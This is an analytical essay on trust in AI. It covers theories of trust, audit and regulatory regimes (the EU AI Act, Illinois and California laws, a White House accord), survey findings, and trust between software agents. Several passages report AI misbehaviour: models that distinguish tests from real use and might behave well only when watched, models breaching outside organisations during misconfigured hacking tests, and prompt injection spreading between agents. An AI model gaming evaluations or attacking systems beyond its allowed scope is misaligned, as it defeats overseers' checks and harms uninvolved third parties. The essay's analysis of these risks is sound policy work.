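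Frameworks that draw on Luhmann largely bypass the issue. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Lukyanenko, Maass and Storey, 2022) treats trust as a matter of interaction between systems and as a way of reducing uncertainty. On this view, trust serves the same purpose for the tenant whether she trusts a lawyer, a law firm or a chatbot. This explains why she stops looking for more evidence, but not whether she should have. Luhmann's own distinction between confidence and trust may be more helpful. A tenant who chooses the chatbot when she could have seen a lawyer shows trust, because she takes a risk she may later regret. If her housing office replaces its staff with a chatbot, she may have no choice, and relying on it would then be closer to confidence.

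In *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, by Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, a specialist in each discipline wrote the section on it, and their accounts of trust in AI differ greatly. The sociological section applies interpersonal trust to a chatbot and system trust to the organisation that made it. The philosophical section says it is misleading to speak of trusting AI at all, because trust requires someone who can answer for what they did. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, warns that developers and users may also mean different things by "trust". He thinks trust in AI can properly mean only a collective reliance on knowledge and on the whole process that produces it, whereas a user may hear a promise of honesty or kindness.

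Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, share Ryan's concern about responsibility but draw a more constructive conclusion. They regard trust as a moral relationship between people, which AI may mediate. Drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands a person through their relationships with others, they want developers to work throughout a system's life with the communities that will use it. A village clinic might deal with the same development team for years, see how it responds to complaints and know that it wants to go on working there. The team would then meet all the conditions for process-based trust that a language model has trouble meeting. A company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly form such relationships with them, and even the clinic would have to start again with a new team if this one left.

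## Audits, laws and credentials for AI: institutional guarantees applied to machines

A village clinic may get to know the people who build its software, but most chatbot users never will. Patients seldom know their surgeon either. They trust him because he has a licence, and passengers board an aircraft without wondering about the pilot's motives. Institution-based trust and system trust don't require knowing the trustee's motives, so they seem the easiest kinds of trust to extend to AI, whose motives are obscure if it has any.

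By October 2026, governments and AI companies had created or promised several guarantees. Most apply to developers of the largest models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and address disasters like a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They do little about everyday mistakes, such as wrong advice about a tenant's deposit.

### Who checks the developers

| Guarantee | Who checks | Who pays | What the check covers | What can follow a failure |
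|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | Presumably the EU | Compliance with the Act, and risks on an EU-wide scale | Fines, or a ban from the market |
| Illinois law (audits from 2028) | An auditor the developer hires | The developer | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own safety plan | Published criticism, or action by the state's attorney general |
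| California registry (from 2029) | A state agency, which can investigate complaints about auditors | Auditors, through fees | Auditors' independence and reporting | Removal from the registry, or referral to the attorney general |
| White House accord | Company staff, an outside evaluator and a board committee | Presumably the company | Whether the company's controls work | The company's promise to fix the fault |

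*Article 91* and *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act set out the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if these don't settle whether the developer is complying, test the model. The Act caps fines for refusing access at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

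*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added detailed rules in July 2026. The Commission's testers can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They can also make the developer switch off any logging of their work. Otherwise, the developer could see the testers' questions and train a model to answer them. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

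The Commission does not have to test every model, so the absence of a fine doesn't show a user that anyone has examined her chatbot.

Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes this requirement as the law's most significant departure from similar laws in California and New York. The engrossed text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other,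 and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

From January 2029, only auditors registered with California may sell audits of the controls that companies need to comply with the state's AI laws (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They must not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from working for the client for a year afterwards, but the final law does not, so an auditor may still hope that a favourable report will lead to a job.

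Registration does not require an examination, unlike a licence to practise accountancy. Auditors list any certifications they hold, explain their procedures and describe themselves in up to 500 words. The agency must also state prominently that it does not endorse the auditors. That disclaimer is sensible, because Shapiro found that swindlers seek official approval to attract customers. But it fits awkwardly with the bill's original purpose. *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, presented outside audits as a way to "sow trust" in AI.

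Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to control its models and to have an internal team, then an outside evaluator, check the controls. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both pass even if one faced a much harder test.

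Some developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this on 12 September 2026 and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Evaluators who work alongside the staff may notice problems that evaluators who visit once a year would miss. The strength of this guarantee will depend on who pays the evaluators and whether they may publish their findings. A company that breaks such a pledge mainly risks its reputation.

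### What makes a guarantee informative

A certificate is informative only if bad models are less likely than good ones to get it. Suppose that 1 in 10 large models is dangerous, and that a test passes 95 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the dangerous ones. Among models that pass, only 2.3 percent are dangerous. If the test instead passes 90 percent of the dangerous ones, 9.5 percent of the models that pass are dangerous, which is so close to the original 10 percent that the certificate is almost useless.

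The Illinois audit may be closer to the second case. The auditor reports whether a developer has written and followed its own plan for preventing catastrophes. If a developer promises to ask a model 100 questions about biological weapons and then asks them, it has followed its plan, even if the questions are too easy to reveal anything.

Such audits still make it harder for a company to skip a test quietly when it is in a hurry, because it must publish its plan and explain each important departure from it. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. But a good report is evidence about the company's conduct, and only indirectly about the model.

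Testing a model directly is also difficult because, unlike a factory chimney, which emits the same smoke whether or not an inspector is there, a language model may behave differently during a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues reported that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would be a mimic in Bacharach and Gambetta's sense, or at least have the same effect, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

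Models also change faster than most things that inspectors certify. In *The stuff we swim in*, Powers, Linnyk and colleagues accept that regulation can work well when conditions are stable, as with periodic car inspections, but argue that regulators fall behind when technology changes quickly. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a yearly audit will come after several releases. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

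An auditor must also be able to report honestly without losing much income. Suppose an auditing firm makes $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. If a critical report would raise its chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, honesty would cost it an expected $2.5 million, even though its fee does not depend on its findings. Auditors in Gujarat were far more truthful when someone other than the audited firm chose and paid them. The EU's arrangement resembles that reformed system, since the Commission selects the experts and checks their ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months. The Illinois arrangement looks more like Gujarat's old system, in which firms chose and paid their own auditors.

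Powers and colleagues warn that a public body that selects auditors may have aims of its own. After the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it must also "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". A body with both tasks may be reluctant to publicise a serious danger in an American model. Powers and colleagues also model the problem with equations from physics, treating culture and technology as force fields, but their warning doesn't depend on this analogy.

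Finally, a guarantee means more if someone is liable when it fails. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) argues that people responsible for greater risks should face greater liability, so that they have more reason to prevent harm. It proposes assigning responsibility either by each party's role or by what that party caused and could have foreseen. The proposal is conceptual and offers no evidence about the size of this effect.

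Illinois does not give victims this kind of protection. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act and that private individuals cannot sue under it. Victims might still sue under other laws, but a developer may be unable to pay. The act counts more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident as catastrophic, which is twice the annual revenue of the smallest developer that must be audited. Without insurance or a public fund, liability on that scale could bankrupt such a developer and leave most victims unpaid.

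Smaller losses should be easier to guarantee. If a company promised to compensate the tenant whenever its chatbot's advice made her lose a valid claim, she could rely more on the advice without knowing anything about the company's motives. In Coleman's terms, the promise would reduce *L*. Somebody would have to decide whether the advice had been wrong, but courts and insurers already make similar decisions about lawyers' advice.

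### When the test does the damage

Evaluators have to let a model try to break into computers to find out whether it can. They normally give it an imitation target in an environment without access to outside systems. In 2026 this separation failed more than once. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and AFP reported in August that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test.

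The organisations that the models attacked had not agreed to take part. They were vulnerable to the developers' conduct without having decided to trust the developers, and the people who exposed these organisations to harm were trying to make AI safer.

Repeated checking is less attractive for tests of a model's hacking ability than it was for pollution audits in Gujarat. When engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings there, the extra measurements cost money but caused no extra pollution. Repeating a hacking test creates another chance of reaching a real target. If that chance is 1 in 200 for each test, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of 100 tests will reach a real target.

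Giving outsiders more access creates a similar problem. An expert with a copy of a model's weights can examine the model thoroughly, but someone might steal the copy. The EU therefore requires experts to maintain security protocols. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors to reading documents on company premises and ban them from taking notes. Such rules protect secrets but make audits harder, and a developer with something to hide could use them to obstruct an audit.

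The breaches are still a poor argument against testing. If a model can attack an outside organisation during a test, it might also do so after release, when far more people can use it. The breaches also revealed faults in developers' controls that an auditor who only read documents might have missed.

They do suggest that someone should check the tests as well as the models. The Illinois bill makes a start by requiring developers to manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to report on those risks, normally every three months. But it sets a very high threshold for reporting incidents. A break-in that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would usually not count, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

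### When the system does the talking

Giddens thought that people judge abstract systems partly by the staff they meet at access points. A tenant who consults a chatbot meets no staff, because the engineers and auditors work out of sight. The chatbot is both the service and the tenant's only point of contact with it.

A flight crew's visible fear would warn passengers of danger. The tenant may get no such warning, because a chatbot's wrong answers can sound as assured as its right ones. Developers can train models to express doubt when they are likely to be wrong. If this training works well, a chatbot's hesitation could be more useful than a flight attendant's worried face, but the tenant can't tell from the chatbot's tone how well the training worked.

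Human staff can also act against the organisation they represent. A nurse may quietly advise a patient to have an operation elsewhere. Because nurses sometimes do this, a patient who gets no such warning has slight evidence that the hospital is sound. If the tenant asks a chatbot whether its maker is careful, the maker's training has helped to shape the reply, so a reassuring answer may be weaker evidence.

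The maker's employees and its auditors are the people who could warn her. The Illinois bill provides for reports from employees who deal with safety risks, and California forbids auditing firms from punishing staff who report misconduct. Such rules may do more to replace the indiscreet nurse than any feature a developer could add to the chatbot.

Trust in Luhmann's later sense also requires users to choose the risk, and some never get to choose. A patient may not know that her hospital uses a model to sort test results, so she can hardly consider an alternative.

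Successful audits could mean that users less often make a conscious choice to trust AI. Few passengers think about aircraft certification when they buy a ticket, and AI users might similarly stop thinking about audits once these became routine. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote that the White House accord "should give people more confidence" in AI, in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Confidence in Luhmann's sense, where people no longer consider alternatives, would spare users a good deal of worry if the controls work, but it would also make them slow to notice if the controls fail.

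Some people already treat AI as part of their surroundings. For *System trust and AI between second nature and traditional society*, Attoungbre and Fritzsche (2025) met repeatedly with small-scale farmers in Morocco to study how trust in a society affects the introduction of AI devices. They found that system trust formed around the devices, while the technology behind them seemed to the farmers a kind of "second nature" to which society was exposed, rather than something for institutions to develop.

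A farmer who thinks of AI much as she thinks of the weather has something close to confidence. She may learn when the device is useful, but she has no reason to ask who audited it. Audits can reassure only people who think somebody is answerable for the technology. This is a single case, and Attoungbre and Fritzsche expect the difficulties to take different forms elsewhere.

### Does trust in institutions carry over to AI?

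Powers and colleagues criticise the usual view that people trust an AI system because they trust its creator and its regulators. If this view is right, people who trust their government more should also have more trust in the models it regulates.

For *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025. The respondents, many of them young students, had all recently used both a Chinese AI product, such as DeepSeek, and a foreign one, such as ChatGPT. They rated both on five-point scales for competence and reliability ("cognitive trust") and for understanding and support ("affective trust"). They also rated the government's handling of AI, including whether the officials in charge were trustworthy.

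On average, participants trusted DeepSeek slightly more than ChatGPT. The table compares people whose trust in the government was one standard deviation below average with those whose trust was one standard deviation above.

| Kind of trust in the model | Trust in government | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | +0.19 |
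| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | +0.09 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | +0.43 |

People who trusted the Chinese government more also trusted ChatGPT more, although it is a foreign product that the government restricts. Some of them were probably more trusting in general, or more inclined to give high ratings. But this can't easily explain why DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT was larger among them. We would expect a larger lead if trust in a government extends to the products it oversees.

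National pride could produce the same pattern. DeepSeek became famous worldwide in January 2025, just before the survey began, and patriotic users may have given high ratings to both the model and the government. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in average trust between students and other participants, but people who use both Chinese and foreign models are unusual in China. The survey also can't show that trust in the government was a good basis for judging the models. If DeepSeek's answers had become less accurate, the same people might still have preferred it.

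*On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) compares 38 countries, using the World Values Survey and a global survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. People tended to trust AI more in countries where they trusted each other less. The correlation was −0.35, so differences between countries in how much people trusted each other accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in trust in AI.

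The paper interprets this as substitution, in which people turn to AI when they distrust other people and institutions. This is plausible in some cases. Someone who expects a clerk to demand a bribe may well prefer a machine.

The comparison between countries is weak evidence that people who distrust others are more likely to trust AI. Rich countries tend to have more trust between people, and the Melbourne and KPMG survey found more trust in AI in emerging economies than in advanced ones. But people in emerging economies may be enthusiastic about AI because they hope it will help their economies grow, regardless of how much they trust each other. National averages also can't show that the individuals who distrust other people are the ones who trust AI.

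The Chinese survey and the comparison of countries need not conflict, because one measured trust in a government and the other measured trust in people generally. A person might distrust strangers, trust the government and use a chatbot that the government has approved. But if people turn to AI because they distrust human institutions, an official audit may do little to reassure them.

### Software agents that meet as strangers

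People increasingly use software agents, programs that can act on their behalf, for example by buying goods. Suppose the traveller who once bought a lamp from an unfamiliar shopkeeper now sends an agent to buy another for $100, and the seller also uses an agent. The two agents have never dealt with each other. Several proposals for such transactions copy the ways people have long produced trust.

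Credentials apply institution-based trust to AI systems. The 2024 paper "IDs for AI Systems", by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier. The traveller's agent could use the identifier to look up the other agent's safety certificates, and after an accident an investigator could use it to find out who was responsible.

A credential helps only if it belongs to the agent that presents it. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) warn in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, a review of security in systems with many agents, that an attacker could steal an agent's digital key and give orders in its name. The stolen key would work as well for the attacker as for the agent. Belfast drivers also worried about impostors, but a gunman posing as a harmless passenger might give himself away by getting a local detail wrong.

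An agent can also start serving someone else while its credential remains genuine. This can happen through prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Raza and colleagues cite studies in which such instructions spread from one agent to another like a computer virus. A surgeon's licence does not prevent strangers from giving him orders either, but surgeons seldom obey such orders, so the licence remains a better guide to whom they serve.

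Deposits work like insurance and escrow, which are also institution-based. The seller could put down money that the traveller would receive if the lamp never came, which would give her what Yamagishi calls assurance. If buyers could prove a fraud 80 percent of the time, the deposit would have to exceed $125 for the seller's expected loss to be more than the $100 he could steal.

However, software can deal with many buyers at once. If the seller's agent takes payments from 40 of them and sends nothing, the seller gains $4,000 and loses one deposit. A Maghribi agent had a similar opportunity when he held several merchants' goods. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of unfinished deals, and somebody has to decide whether each lamp arrived. The threat of losing the deposit affects only the agent's owner, who can respond by choosing more careful software.

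Reputation registries copy process-based trust. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, describes registries for agents' identities, client feedback and independent checks of the agents' work. Deposits could support these checks. Users would also need system trust because they would rely on the blockchain to keep the records intact.

A registry of ratings for AI agents would have a worse problem with fake ratings than eBay. An eBay seller needed a few minutes to open a new account, whereas a program could create a thousand agents almost immediately and have them rate each other highly. If each rating cost one cent to record, a thousand false ones would cost only $10. Buyers' agents could ignore ratings from unknown agents, but then honest newcomers would struggle to get started.

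Agents might also trust others that are like them, such as those built on the same model. This would copy characteristic-based trust. It would be risky because any agent can claim to be built on a particular model, and even if the claim were true, two copies of the same model could fall for the same trick.

Deposits and reputations work better if each agent can be traced to a person or company with something to lose. Friedman and Resnick's proposal to give each person one free name that they could never replace would therefore suit software agents well. A seller could run a thousand agents, but they would all share the reputation attached to his name.
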